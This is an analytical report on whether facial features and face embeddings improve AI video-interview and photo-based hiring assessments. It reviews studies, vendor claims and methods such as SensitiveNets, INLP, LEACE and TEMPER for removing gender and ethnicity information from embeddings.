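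The test shows convincingly that irrelevant parts of the picture changed the profile. The bookshelf result is probably the strongest, because the performance stays exactly the same when a recording is altered, but not when an actress repeats it. The test is much weaker evidence about ethnicity or gender. Darkening a video changes the lighting of the whole scene, and that result concerns one woman. Nobody edited a candidate's apparent gender or ethnicity and left the rest alone, so Retorio's claim that its profile works "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity" remains largely untested. The claim is worth testing because Retorio also says its model draws on observers' ratings, which can include reactions to a face.

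Drage and Mackereth report that myInterview, another video product, gave different personality results when journalists at MIT Technology Review took its test in a different language. That casts doubt on the product's reliability but doesn't show whether the face affects the result. Drage and Mackereth also write that HireVue stopped using AI on its videos after an external audit. A buyer can't infer from this that the audit found bias, or that the company's remaining text analysis is free of it.

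## Whether facial features improve an assessment

In the best studies of recorded interviews, facial features added little or nothing to what models could predict from candidates' words. A large study of photographs and careers found a very weak link between faces and pay. None of these studies tested whether scores based on faces predict job performance, which is what an employer needs to know.

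### What the face has to add

A face can predict an outcome and still be useless in an assessment, if the other inputs already hold the same information. Psychologists call the improvement from an extra input its incremental validity. Suppose a score from a candidate's words has a correlation of r₁ with the outcome, a score from the face has a correlation of r₂, and the two scores have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other. The best weighted sum of the two then has a correlation of R with the outcome, where

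R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose an assessment score correlates with the outcome at r₁ = 0.45 and a face score does at r₂ = 0.16. If the two scores are unrelated, their multiple correlation with the outcome, R, is 0.48. If the correlation between them, r₁₂, is 0.36, R is 0.45 and the face score adds nothing. This happens whenever r₁₂ equals r₂/r₁.

The outcome being predicted also matters. Most interview studies predict a rater's impression of the candidate, while studies of photographs often predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. An employer wants to predict job performance, and a model that reproduces raters' impressions also reproduces their mistakes.

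### Recorded interviews

In their study predicting gender from words, voice and visual features, Booth and colleagues collected mock interviews for a team-leader job from 733 people, mostly students. At least three trained research assistants watched each interview and rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether the person would do the job well. The raters agreed moderately (a reliability of 0.67). Their ratings correlated only weakly with tests of general ability (0.15) and verbal ability (0.22).

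Booth and colleagues then selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical average ratings and trained random forests to predict the ratings. The models used about 5,650 features of the words, 125 of the voice and 250 of the face and body. The features were interpretable measurements, such as how strongly someone raised their cheeks, not face embeddings.

To remove gender information, they trained another model to predict gender, dropped the ten features that were most useful for the prediction, and repeated this until the model predicted gender no better than chance. The table gives results before and after this step, averaged over 100 training runs. The selection ratio is for the top tenth of candidates.

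| Features | Correlation with ratings, before | After | Selection ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Face and body | 0.16 | none left | 0.52 | none left |
| All together | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Adding voice, face and body to the words raised the correlation by 0.01, which is too little to distinguish from no improvement. Booth and colleagues didn't test words and voice without the face, so we can't attribute even this small increase to facial features.

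Removing gender information eliminated every visual feature. The reduced model that Booth and colleagues considered the best compromise between accuracy and fairness therefore used about 3,760 features of the words, eight of the voice and none of the face. The published results still list a correlation of 0.07 for the visual model after removal, which is hard to reconcile with a model that has no features left.

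The selection ratio divides the smaller selection rate by the larger, so chance alone pushes it below 1. If an employer picked 52 of these 524 people at random, the ratio would average about 0.82. The 0.87 for words is therefore no sign of bias, and the 0.76 for all features together could easily be chance. The 0.52 for the visual features is harder to attribute to chance. It corresponds to selecting about 18 people of one gender and 34 of the other, although the raters had scored men and women equally.

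The visual model also ranked women more accurately than it ranked men, with a correlation 0.15 higher. This happened in all 100 runs, but every run used the same 262 women and 262 men, so a gap of that size could still be due to chance in who took part.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to face embeddings, which contain less information about expressions and more about permanent appearance. An embedding might predict raters' impressions better than action units do, for example if raters favour attractive people, but that kind of accuracy would be a poor reason to use it.

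#### A neural network with the same three inputs

In *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment*, Putra, Azizah and colleagues used 1,891 recorded answers from 260 people, collected by the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation. Five raters had scored each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers fed the words into the language model BERT and adjusted its representation of each word using measurements of the speaker's voice and face at that moment. The free program OpenFace produced 709 facial measurements per word, including landmarks, gaze direction, head position and action units. Training also gave extra weight to the kinds of answers on which the network made large errors, which was meant to help disadvantaged groups without needing data on who belonged to them.

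| Inputs | Correlation with ratings | Typical error, in rating points | Correct yes/no decisions | Gap between men and women in "yes" decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.63 | 1.64 | 50% | 4.6 points |
| Words and voice | 0.41 | 1.71 | 62% | 8.4 points |
| Words and face | 0.38 | 1.40 | 60% | 8.0 points |
| All three | 0.53 | 0.83 | 66% | 7.2 points |

In the study by Putra and colleagues, the model that used only words ranked candidates best, and ranking is what matters for a shortlist. They conclude that adding voice and face makes the model more accurate but somewhat less fair, though the gain in accuracy depends on the measure. The words-only model's large error must come mostly from scores that were too high, too low or too spread out, which a vendor can fix by rescaling them. After ideal rescaling, the typical error is the ratings' standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where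 r is the correlation between scores and ratings. That is 0.78 standard deviations for words alone and 0.85 for all three inputs, so the apparent advantage of adding the face disappears.

The results are also erratic. Adding the voice lowered the correlation sharply, and then adding the face as well raised it again. A network trained on only 1,215 examples may well give different figures on another run, so this experiment doesn't show that the face harms a ranking either. The gender gaps are even less certain. With 372 test recordings, a gap has a standard error of about 5 points, and Putra and colleagues had to guess each person's gender with an image classifier.

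Some other studies can't answer the question because they left out what candidates said. According to Putra and colleagues, *Grading Video Interviews with Fairness Considerations* (Singhania and colleagues, 2020) used a penalised linear regression to predict interview scores from only voice, head position and facial action units. Even if such a model predicted scores well, that would not show that the face adds anything to a transcript.

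### First Impressions and its raters

The largest public dataset in this field is First Impressions, whose ratings, as noted earlier, correlated weakly with gender and ethnicity. It contains 10,000 clips of 15 seconds each, cut from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera, many of them giving beauty tips or answering viewers' questions. Online crowd workers compared the clips, and a statistical model turned their choices into scores from 0 to 1 for personality and for whether to invite the speaker to a job interview. The speakers were not applying for a job, and the workers knew nothing about the job the interview would be for.

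Besides the slight preference for women, ratings were highest for Asian speakers, followed by Caucasian and then African-American speakers. The same correlation implies a larger gap in ratings when one group is much smaller than the other. If African-American speakers appeared in one clip out of ten, their correlation of −0.068 would correspond to a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations. The gap for gender, where the groups are of similar size, is 0.14.

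#### What two winning models did with the ratings

One of the best entries in a public challenge on these data came from Boğaziçi and Namık Kemal universities in Turkey. It combined a face-recognition network, fine-tuned on more than 30,000 pictures of emotional expressions, with measurements of the scene and the sound. It is one of the published systems most similar to a hiring system that uses a face embedding. Another successful entry, from the University of Rochester, used facial landmarks, other facial measurements, the voice and simple word counts.

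Both models increased the advantage of women. The selection ratio for men had been above 0.8 in the ratings but fell below 0.8 in several tests. Both models also gave Asian speakers lower interview scores than Caucasian speakers, the reverse of the raters' preference. Very few clips showed Asian speakers, so the models may have had too little data to learn from. The Rochester model's scores differed from the ratings by 0.3 standard deviations for Asian speakers and 0.4 for African-American speakers, with no detectable difference for Caucasian speakers.

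A weak model can make a small bias more damaging without adding any bias of its own. Suppose women have an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations in the ratings. If an employer selects the top 20% by rating, men are selected at about 0.82 times the rate of women. Now suppose a model identifies gender perfectly but otherwise predicts the ratings poorly, with an overall correlation of 0.4. Its scores are much less spread out than the ratings, because it misses most of the differences among people of the same gender, but the average gap between men and women is unchanged. That gap is now about 0.35 standard deviations of the scores, and the ratio of selection rates drops to about 0.6. A face input is likely to have this effect because it reveals gender much more clearly than merit.

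#### Accuracy figures that sound better than they are

Putra and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.92 for an earlier model on First Impressions and 0.66 for their own best version, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.66 is the share of correct yes/no decisions. The 0.92 uses the challenge's definition of accuracy, which is one minus the average absolute error. Because the ratings have a standard deviation of only about 0.15, a model that gave everybody the average score would have an accuracy of about 0.88 by that definition. The correlation is more informative, and Putra and colleagues' models reached between 0.38 and 0.40 with words, voice and face together.

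Another risk is that several clips can come from the same video. If one clip is in the training data and another in the test data, a model with a face embedding can recognise the speaker and reproduce the rating from training. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor kept all recordings of a person in only one of the two sets. This matters in practice because at least one vendor has used First Impressions to pretrain its product.

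### Personality from a photograph

The best case for using faces comes from research on careers. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) estimated personality from the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 MBA graduates of 110 US business schools and compared the estimates with the graduates' careers. They used the Big Five, a standard personality model covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and called their version the "Photo Big 5".

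#### Where the personality scores come from

Kachur, Osin and colleagues developed the original software in 2020. They asked volunteers to submit photographs of themselves and complete a personality questionnaire, then trained neural networks to predict the answers from the faces. Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs* gives the number of pictures as 31,367. Guenzel and colleagues used an updated version based on data from 128,453 people.

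In the original validation, the correlations between the predictions and people's own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait and gender. Guenzel and colleagues point out that ratings by peers, such as co-workers, don't do much better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41. Still, a correlation of 0.36 leaves 87% of the variation unexplained. If the software ranked two random men on conscientiousness, the trait it predicts best, its ranking would match their questionnaire scores about 62% of the time. At a correlation of 0.14, it would match about 54% of the time.

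The link between face and personality is plausible. Guenzel and colleagues give three possible causes: genes that affect both, hormones that affect both, and the way other people's reactions to a face shape its owner's behaviour. They leave it to other researchers to determine which of these matter.

#### Data and controls

Guenzel and colleagues started with 146,326 profile pictures. The software rejected about a quarter of them, for example because the lighting was uneven or the face was too small. An employer would need another way to assess applicants whose pictures the software rejected.

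The pay figures are estimates that Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, calculates from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study can therefore show that some faces are more common in well-paid positions, but not who earns more or works better than a colleague in the same position.

The full analysis controls for race, age, graduation year, business school and an automatic attractiveness score. It also controls for properties of the picture such as blur, glasses, facial expression and signs of digital editing.

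#### How large the effects are

Guenzel and colleagues combined the five traits into the measure that best predicted pay, then compared the fifth of graduates who scored highest on it with the fifth who scored lowest.

| Difference in estimated first pay after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top against bottom fifth of photo personality, controlling only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
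| The same with all the controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| The same, also within the same occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| White against Black graduates, with all the controls | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The 4.3% for men is equivalent to moving up nine places in the ranking of business schools. Men in the top fifth, by the mix that best predicted tenure, also stayed 20% longer in their first job, and women stayed 37% longer. These differences between large groups are meaningful, and with so many people, the link with pay is unlikely to be a coincidence.

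The photo scores are much less useful for judging one applicant. The middle half of the men's estimated salaries ran from about $89,000 to $179,000. Given that spread, the 8.4% gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between the photo scores and pay. If two men were picked at random, the one with the higher score would be the better paid about 52% of the time. For women the figure is about 53%, and with all the controls it is about 51% for both sexes. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave most of the variation in pay unexplained, but note that the same is true of business school rankings, which employers use anyway.

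The paper overstates the effect of the photo scores relative to that of attractiveness. It describes the 4.3% difference for men as substantially larger than the effect of attractiveness, which is 1.4% per standard deviation. But the 4.3% is the difference between the top and bottom fifths of photo scores, which are about 2.8 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution. Per standard deviation, the effect of the photo scores is about 1.5%, practically the same as that of attractiveness.

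#### Did grades and test scores explain the link?

Guenzel and colleagues also obtained grades, entrance test scores and self-reported race for 1,374 graduates of several top business schools, and matched 1,100 of them to LinkedIn profiles. The photo scores correlated only weakly with grades and test scores. The gap in pay was about 22% for men and 16% for women, and it hardly changed when they controlled for academic results.

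The sample is too small for the size of this gap to be strong evidence of incremental validity. The researchers chose the mix of traits that best fitted these same people's pay, so some gap would appear even if the traits were unrelated to pay. That gap is typically about 2.8 × σ × √(5/n), where n is the number of people, 5 is the number of traits and σ is the spread of pay on a logarithmic scale. If the sample had 700 men and 400 women, and pay varied as much as in the main data, chance alone would produce gaps of about 12% for men and 16% for women. The result for women would then be no better than chance. In the main sample, the same calculation gives about 1% for men and 2% for women, so most of the effect there is real.

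#### What the scores might be measuring

Nobody checked whether the scores measured the graduates' personalities. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* covers the research for a general audience, and Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* criticises it sharply, partly for this lack of independent validation. Guenzel and colleagues compared scores from 273 people's LinkedIn pictures with scores from their school directory pictures, taken eight years earlier on average, and found them fairly similar. This shows that the software responds to something lasting, but faces are lasting too, so it doesn't show that the software measures personality.

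The correlations between the face-based trait scores differed so much between men and women that they are a reason to doubt the scores. Conscientiousness and agreeableness had a correlation of −0.30 among men and +0.51 among women. For conscientiousness and extraversion, the correlations were +0.70 and +0.03, respectively. Personality seems unlikely to be organised so differently in men and women. Kachur and colleagues had trained a separate network for each gender, and the two networks may have learned to respond to different aspects of appearance.

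With a separate network for each gender, the software also needs a person's gender before it can score their face. A vendor that copied this design would be deliberately sorting applicants by gender, which is different from gender leaking into the scores by accident.

Controlling for race may not have removed its influence either. In the main sample, Guenzel and colleagues inferred race from the picture and the name. In the smaller sample, the correlation between inferred and self-reported race was 0.77 for Black graduates and only 0.51 for Hispanic ones. Even at 0.77, the control captures only about 59% of the variation in the self-reported category, and a number computed from the face could easily capture some of the rest.

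Even with perfect controls, certain faces might predict success only because employers preferred them for no good reason. Employers decided who got the well-paid jobs, usually after seeing the applicants. If such a preference influenced their decisions, pay would be a biased label, like the recruiters' ratings in the earlier examples. Controlling for an automatic attractiveness score removes only the part of this preference that the score captures.

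#### The authors' warnings

The 2025 abstract called the method suitable for wide adoption in research and hiring, but the paper says readers should not take it as advocacy for screening job applicants this way. Guenzel and colleagues call the technique "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because it draws conclusions about people from features they can hardly change. An applicant who worked to become more conscientious might get no credit for it, because their face would look the same.

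They are less worried about discrimination by race or gender, since a company can program an algorithm to give equal results for each group. They think it is harder to justify rejecting one White man rather than another because of his face. The abstract of Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), a later version of the paper, no longer recommends the method for hiring and says that its growing use in screening "raises important ethical concerns". It also reports that people tend to work in occupations that suit their photo traits and earn more when they do.

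### The comparison with physiognomy

Physiognomy is the old practice of judging character from the face. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a favourable post on an economics blog, called the research "somewhat of a comeback for physiognomy". Others use the word as a condemnation. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* describes an app that told the writer that a square jaw was a sign of long-term commitment. This shows that the app is silly, but it is weak evidence against a study of nearly 100,000 careers.

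Drage and Mackereth make a more serious argument about hiring tools in general. They argue that observers assign character to a face rather than detect it there, and that ideas about race and gender influence which looks and gestures count as confident or trustworthy. In their view, a tool that learns from observers therefore helps to create the traits it is supposed to detect. They trace the idea of reading character from appearance to the early twentieth century, when Katherine Blackford taught employers to select staff by their faces, using methods rooted in scientific racism.

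The idea that faces reveal personality has a shameful history, but the two could still be weakly correlated. The point about observers is right for First Impressions and the recorded interviews, though, because the "true" score there is only what observers thought. It applies less directly to the Photo Big 5, where the people in the training pictures described themselves. It still matters there because employers' reactions to faces affect the careers that the scores are supposed to predict.

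### The missing evidence on job performance

Inferring personality from a face does little to predict job performance unless the face is strongly related to personality and personality is strongly related to performance. Suppose conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with performance in some job, and the face is related to performance only through conscientiousness. Even with the highest correlation that Kachur and colleagues found, 0.36, the face would have a correlation of only 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.07 with performance. It would explain about half a percent of the variance in performance, and would add less than that if a questionnaire or an interview had already captured some of the same information.

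A vendor could test whether facial features improve an assessment by scoring applicants with and without them, then comparing both sets of scores with later job performance. Where possible, the performance measure should be something like sales or error rates rather than supervisor ratings, since supervisors may react to faces too.

Such a test would need roughly 700 employees to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the improvement were as small as the one Booth and colleagues found for ratings, from 0.45 to 0.46. An employer also has performance figures only for people it hired, and selection makes any correlation look weaker. If a score has a correlation of 0.3 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires the top 20% by that score, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.15. A small study that finds no benefit from facial features is therefore inconclusive.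 But because the vendor claims a benefit, it should have to show one before an employer accepts the added risk of bias.

### What vendors have done

HireVue, long the best-known company in this market, used to say that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence, communication skills and personality (quoted in slides by Guenzel and colleagues). In January 2021 it announced that it had given up visual analysis. It said that language analysis had improved so much that visual features no longer added significantly to its predictions. It also said that it had already stopped including them in new assessments in early 2020.

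HireVue's reason matches what Booth and colleagues found, and it is somewhat credible because the company was giving up a feature it had advertised. But facial analysis had also brought HireVue years of bad publicity, which gave it another motive to drop the feature. According to Drage and Mackereth, HireVue then used software based on its retired video system to analyse keywords in candidates' answers.

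Other vendors continued to use video. When Drage and Mackereth examined the market in 2022, Retorio said it analysed speech, gestures and brief facial expressions to produce a Big Five profile. It used FaceReader Online, a program that analyses facial expressions, and said its training data covered more than 100,000 people from around the world. Retorio also said it compared average personality scores between groups and would correct any significant differences. Equal averages would be reassuring about one kind of bias, but they would not show that the scores were accurate, because random scores would also have equal averages.

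myInterview's promotional material was contradictory. One page said that the software looked only at what candidates say and not at how they look while saying it. A guide from the same company said that its algorithms interpret body language as well as transcripts. Of ten video interview products on a 2020 list by the trade publication TechTarget, Drage and Mackereth found five whose makers claimed to reduce bias without offering evidence.

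## Removing gender and ethnicity from the embedding

A vendor that wants to keep using face embeddings in its scoring model can try to remove the gender and ethnicity information from them first. A removal method alters each embedding with a fixed formula and leaves the recognition network unchanged. The vendor fits the formula once, on faces whose gender or ethnicity is known, and can then apply it to new candidates without knowing theirs.

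Several well-known methods hide gender only from simple probes, and a neural network can still recover it almost as well as before. A method published in 2026 hides gender much better, but it is less reliable for ethnicity.

### SensitiveNets

Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, proposed the method that Peña and colleagues later used in FairCVtest. It learns a map from the old embedding to a new one with 1,024 numbers. To keep different people apart, it uses the triplet loss that also trains recognition networks. To hide gender, it adds a penalty for every picture:

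penalty = log(1 + |0.9 − P|)

P is the probability that a gender classifier, called the detector, assigns to one fixed answer, such as "male", regardless of the person's recorded gender. The penalty is zero when P is 0.9. If the fixed answer is "male", the penalty is 0.63 for a woman's picture with P = 0.02 but only 0.08 for a man's with P = 0.98, so training mostly changes the embeddings of women until the detector classifies them as men.

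1. Train the detector to tell men from women on the current embeddings.
2. Hold the detector fixed and train a layer that keeps both the triplet loss and the penalty low.
3. Train the detector again on the altered embeddings, where it may find differences that it missed before.
4. Repeat, and add further layers in the same way. To remove ethnicity as well, alternate between a gender detector and an ethnicity detector.

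The retraining is essential because a low penalty shows only that one detector fails on the map's output. The penalty itself is a poor measure of leakage, because a detector that always outputs 50% produces a penalty of 0.34, hardly less than the average of 0.35 from the accurate detector in the example.

Morales and colleagues needed at least three layers. But the layers are linear, and several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Öztürk and colleagues point out that extra layers therefore add rounds of training but no flexibility.

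### Linear erasure

Some methods remove only what a linear probe could use, which takes little more than algebra. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A linear probe with weights w reads gender from the weighted sum w·x of the embedding's numbers. INLP deletes this sum from the embedding:

x′ = x − w(w·x) / ‖w‖²

Afterwards w·x′ is zero for everyone, so this probe can no longer distinguish between people. A newly trained linear probe often still can, because several weighted sums may each contain part of the information. INLP therefore trains another probe, removes its weighted sum too, and repeats this until new linear probes fail.

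INLP may take more rounds than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on group averages protected word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the information less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are enough. Under the usual error measures, a linear predictor's error is at least as large as it would be if every embedding were replaced by its group's average. If all groups have the same average, there is nothing left for the predictor to use, and it can do no better than give everyone the same answer. The converse also holds: if the averages differ, some linear predictor does better. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with one formula:

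x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

1. Subtract the average embedding μ of all faces.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread.
3. Use P to pick out the part that lies along the difference between the group averages. This is one direction for two groups and at most three for four groups.
4. Undo the rescaling with W⁺ and subtract the result from the original embedding.

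This formula changes the embeddings less than any other linear formula that equalises the averages. The averages are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the formula, so they may differ slightly for new faces.

#### An example with two numbers

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the data consist of two men and two women.

| Person | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
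| Man 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Woman 1 | (1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Woman 2 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |

Before erasure, the sign of the first number reveals each person's gender. The average is (−1, 0) for men and (1, 0) for women, so LEACE sets the first number to 0 for everyone, which makes both averages (0, 0). A linear probe trained in the usual way, for example by logistic regression, now gives all four people a 50% probability of being a woman.

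LEACE has made the groups' averages equal, but not their spread. The women are still 3 units from the centre and the men only 1, so a circle of radius 2 around the centre separates the groups perfectly. A neural network could easily learn such a boundary.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal selection, even by a linear scoring model. If the score were just the second number, men and women would have the same average score, but an employer who picked the top candidate would pick a woman.

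### Keeping fewer numbers

A cruder approach is to shorten the embedding without regard to gender. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes weighted sums of the 512 numbers and orders these sums by how much they vary between pictures. The vendor keeps the first few and drops the rest. This probably works because gender shows up as small differences in many numbers, and a shorter embedding has fewer of these differences to add up.

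Öztürk and colleagues measured the effect on embeddings from an ArcFace network. In the table, leakage is the balanced accuracy of the strongest of several probes (chance is 50% for gender and 25% for ethnicity). Verification accuracy is the true match rate at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

| Numbers kept | Gender leakage | Ethnicity leakage | Verification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512, unaltered | 96.0% | 90.0% | 97.6% |
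| 128 | 93.4% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| 62 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| 42 | 70.7% | 48.5% | 92.0% |
| 22 | 58.4% | 35.1% | 82.3% |

Keeping a random selection of the original numbers worked almost as well as PCA, so the length of the embedding seems to matter more than which numbers remain.

By the formulas derived earlier, a gender readout with 96% accuracy passes on 85% to 92% of a penalty in the ratings, while one with 58.4% accuracy passes on only 3% to 17%. These ranges assume that the probes found nearly all the gender information in the embedding.

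### TEMPER

TEMPER, Öztürk and colleagues' removal method, starts from the PCA result and uses gender labels to improve it. Once trained, it maps the embedding linearly to a shorter one and scales the result to length 1. Its training resembles that of SensitiveNets, but aims for uncertainty instead of a fixed answer.

1. Start with the map that keeps the first k principal components.
2. Train a classifier, made up of a neural network and a linear probe, to predict gender from the shortened embeddings.
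3. Adjust the map to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.
4. Alternate between the two, with three updates of the classifier for every update of the map.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the classifier gives a probability q that the person is a woman, the entropy is

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This entropy is 0.10 when q is 0.98 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when q is 0.5. If the classifier always gives the best possible probabilities, maximum entropy means that the shortened embedding contains no information about gender. A real classifier only approximates those probabilities, so Öztürk and colleagues don't treat its uncertainty as proof that gender information is gone.

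The map could make the gender classifier uncertain by giving everyone the same embedding. To prevent this, training penalises changes in the similarity between two pictures of the same person. Gender information could also move into parts of the embedding that the classifier no longer uses, so the classifier trains on altered embeddings from both current and earlier steps. Another network is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from the shortened embedding and some extra numbers reserved for gender, which trains the map to keep everything except gender. The developers discard this network after training.

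The starting point for training had a large effect on gender leakage. With 42 numbers and a strong emphasis on removal, leakage was 51.7% when training started from PCA and 65.8% when it started from random values. The similarity penalty preserved a lot of verification accuracy, while the memory of earlier embeddings and the reconstruction made less difference.

### The original results for SensitiveNets

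Morales and colleagues trained three types of probe on 9,000 images from DiveFace and tested them on 1,800 images of other people. The embeddings came from a ResNet-50 recognition network.

| Probe | Gender, before | Gender, after | Ethnicity, before | Ethnicity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.7% | 58.8% | 98.8% | 55.1% |
| Support vector machine | 96.2% | 56.3% | 98.2% | 54.1% |
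| Random forest | 95.1% | 54.6% | 97.3% | 53.5% |

On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an easy recognition benchmark, the share of picture pairs judged correctly fell from 98.4% to 95.8%. Errors therefore rose from 1.6% to 4.2%, though Morales and colleagues call the drop in accuracy small.

The paper's own figures don't support its claim that the method guarantees nobody who processes the altered embeddings can exploit the sensitive information. Probes still predicted ethnicity with 53% to 55% accuracy, where chance across the three groups is 33%, so a good deal of information remained. Gender was also easier to predict on a second dataset, CelebA, where probes reached 65% to 67% accuracy after removal. At that accuracy, somewhere between a tenth and a third of a gender penalty would still reach the scores.

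### The 2026 comparison

Öztürk and colleagues tested TEMPER, ten earlier methods and plain shortening on embeddings from the same network. They fitted every method on VGGFace2, a large collection of celebrity pictures. They then trained new probes on the altered embeddings of about three million pictures and tested them on people from other datasets. They used a neural network with four hidden layers, a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine as probes, and counted the best result as the leakage.

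LEACE prevented linear probes from recovering gender and ethnicity, as its proof guarantees, but a neural network could still recover both. For gender, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while the neural network reached 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before. For ethnicity, the linear probe fell to 26.0% and the neural network stayed at 89.5%. Verification accuracy didn't change, which is consistent with how little LEACE had removed. After 20 rounds of INLP, a linear probe was also at chance, but the strongest probe still reached 95.8%.

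The same thing happens with other networks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA faces from four general-purpose image networks to try to hide attributes such as high cheekbones. Afterwards, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, but neural-network probes reached 0.86 to 0.90.

LEACE can still help if the scoring model is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, but it offers practically no protection if the model is a neural network or a random forest.

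SensitiveNets also failed in this comparison, for which Öztürk and colleagues had to write their own version. Neither that version nor INLP brought gender leakage below 92% at any setting. With five layers, SensitiveNets left gender leakage at 94.8%.

The next table shows the highest verification accuracy that each method kept at a given level of leakage. Öztürk and colleagues call leakage near chance if it is at most 52.5% for gender or 27.5% for ethnicity. Among the earlier methods, FaRM, a neural network originally designed for text, kept the highest accuracy when gender leakage was near chance.

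| Method | Gender near chance | Gender at most 60% | Ethnicity near chance | Ethnicity at most 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, LEACE, SensitiveNets | never reached | never reached | never reached | never reached |
| PCA | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 82.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | never reached | 79.9% |
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 95.0% |

With gender near chance, TEMPER keeps 82.4%, compared with 97.6% for unaltered embeddings. Its lead over FaRM is unlikely to be due to who was in the test set, since it held up when Öztürk and colleagues resampled the people 1,000 times. The exact loss depends on the threshold used for "near chance". Another setting of TEMPER missed the 52.5% threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points and kept 88.2%.

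Much of this success comes from shortening the embedding. With an embedding of 22 numbers, PCA alone reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and TEMPER's training reduced it further to 52.2%. Several older methods gained nothing from using gender labels. Multi-IVE, for example, discards the principal components that best predict gender. With 128 components left, it had a gender leakage of 75.2% and a verification accuracy of 90.2%. PCA with 42 components had lower leakage and higher accuracy.

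#### Ethnicity and stronger probes

The near-chance result for ethnicity did not hold under a harder test. Öztürk and colleagues split the people in the test set into two halves, trained new probes on one half and tested them on the other, so the training and test pictures were of the same kind. Every ethnicity setting they tested now exceeded the 27.5% threshold. Leakage was still low in the two best settings, at 28.7% and 30.0%, but it rose from 36.2% to 53.4% in the setting that had kept 95.0% verification accuracy. For gender, a setting with 22 numbers stayed near chance.

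The harder test is more relevant to hiring. A scoring model learns from an employer's past candidates and then scores new people in similar recordings, so it has the same advantage as the stronger probes. Probes trained on celebrity pictures could therefore underestimate the leakage.

Each TEMPER map also removes only one attribute, while a hiring system would usually need to remove both gender and ethnicity. The figures for the two attributes come from separate maps, and Öztürk and colleagues leave removing several attributes at once to future work.

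### Why SensitiveNets did better in FairCVtest

In the 2020 version of FairCVtest, a model trained on biased scores picked 50 men and 50 women after SensitiveNets had altered the embeddings. That seems hard to reconcile with the gender leakage of almost 95% in the other study. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy, but neither tested which ones do.

- The scoring model in FairCVtest received only 20 numbers per face. In the later comparison, cutting the embedding to 22 numbers with PCA removed most of the gender information without any other treatment. Compression can't be the whole explanation, since the same 20 numbers led to a selection of 77% men before removal.
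- The scoring model had only about 450 parameters. It may have been unable to find information that a large neural network can extract after training on millions of pictures. If so, the balanced selection shows that this small model couldn't use what was left, not that nothing was left.
- The recognition networks may store gender differently. Morales and colleagues could classify gender accurately with a single linear layer on their ResNet-50 embeddings, whereas a linear probe reached only 65.1% on the ArcFace embeddings. A method that relies on a simple detector has a much easier job in the first case.
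- The reimplementation may differ from the original, for which there is no public code. The paper's text describes the detector as a single layer, while a figure shows an additional hidden layer. The single-layer version read gender with only about 60% accuracy on the ArcFace embeddings, so it could penalise little of what was there. But the version with the hidden layer also left gender leakage above 93%. The original training pictures were no longer available either.

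The most likely explanation seems to be that the scoring model was small and that a simple detector could easily find gender in the embeddings. If so, the FairCVtest result is weak evidence about a vendor that uses a modern recognition network and a larger scoring model. Running SensitiveNets on both kinds of embedding, with the same probes, would help test this explanation.

### What removal costs in hiring

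All these comparisons measure how much removal lowers verification accuracy, because their main purpose is to protect the stored templates of recognition systems. A scoring model doesn't need to identify candidates, so the relevant loss in hiring is the loss of job-related information. A drop in verification accuracy from 97.6% to 82.4% doesn't measure that loss.

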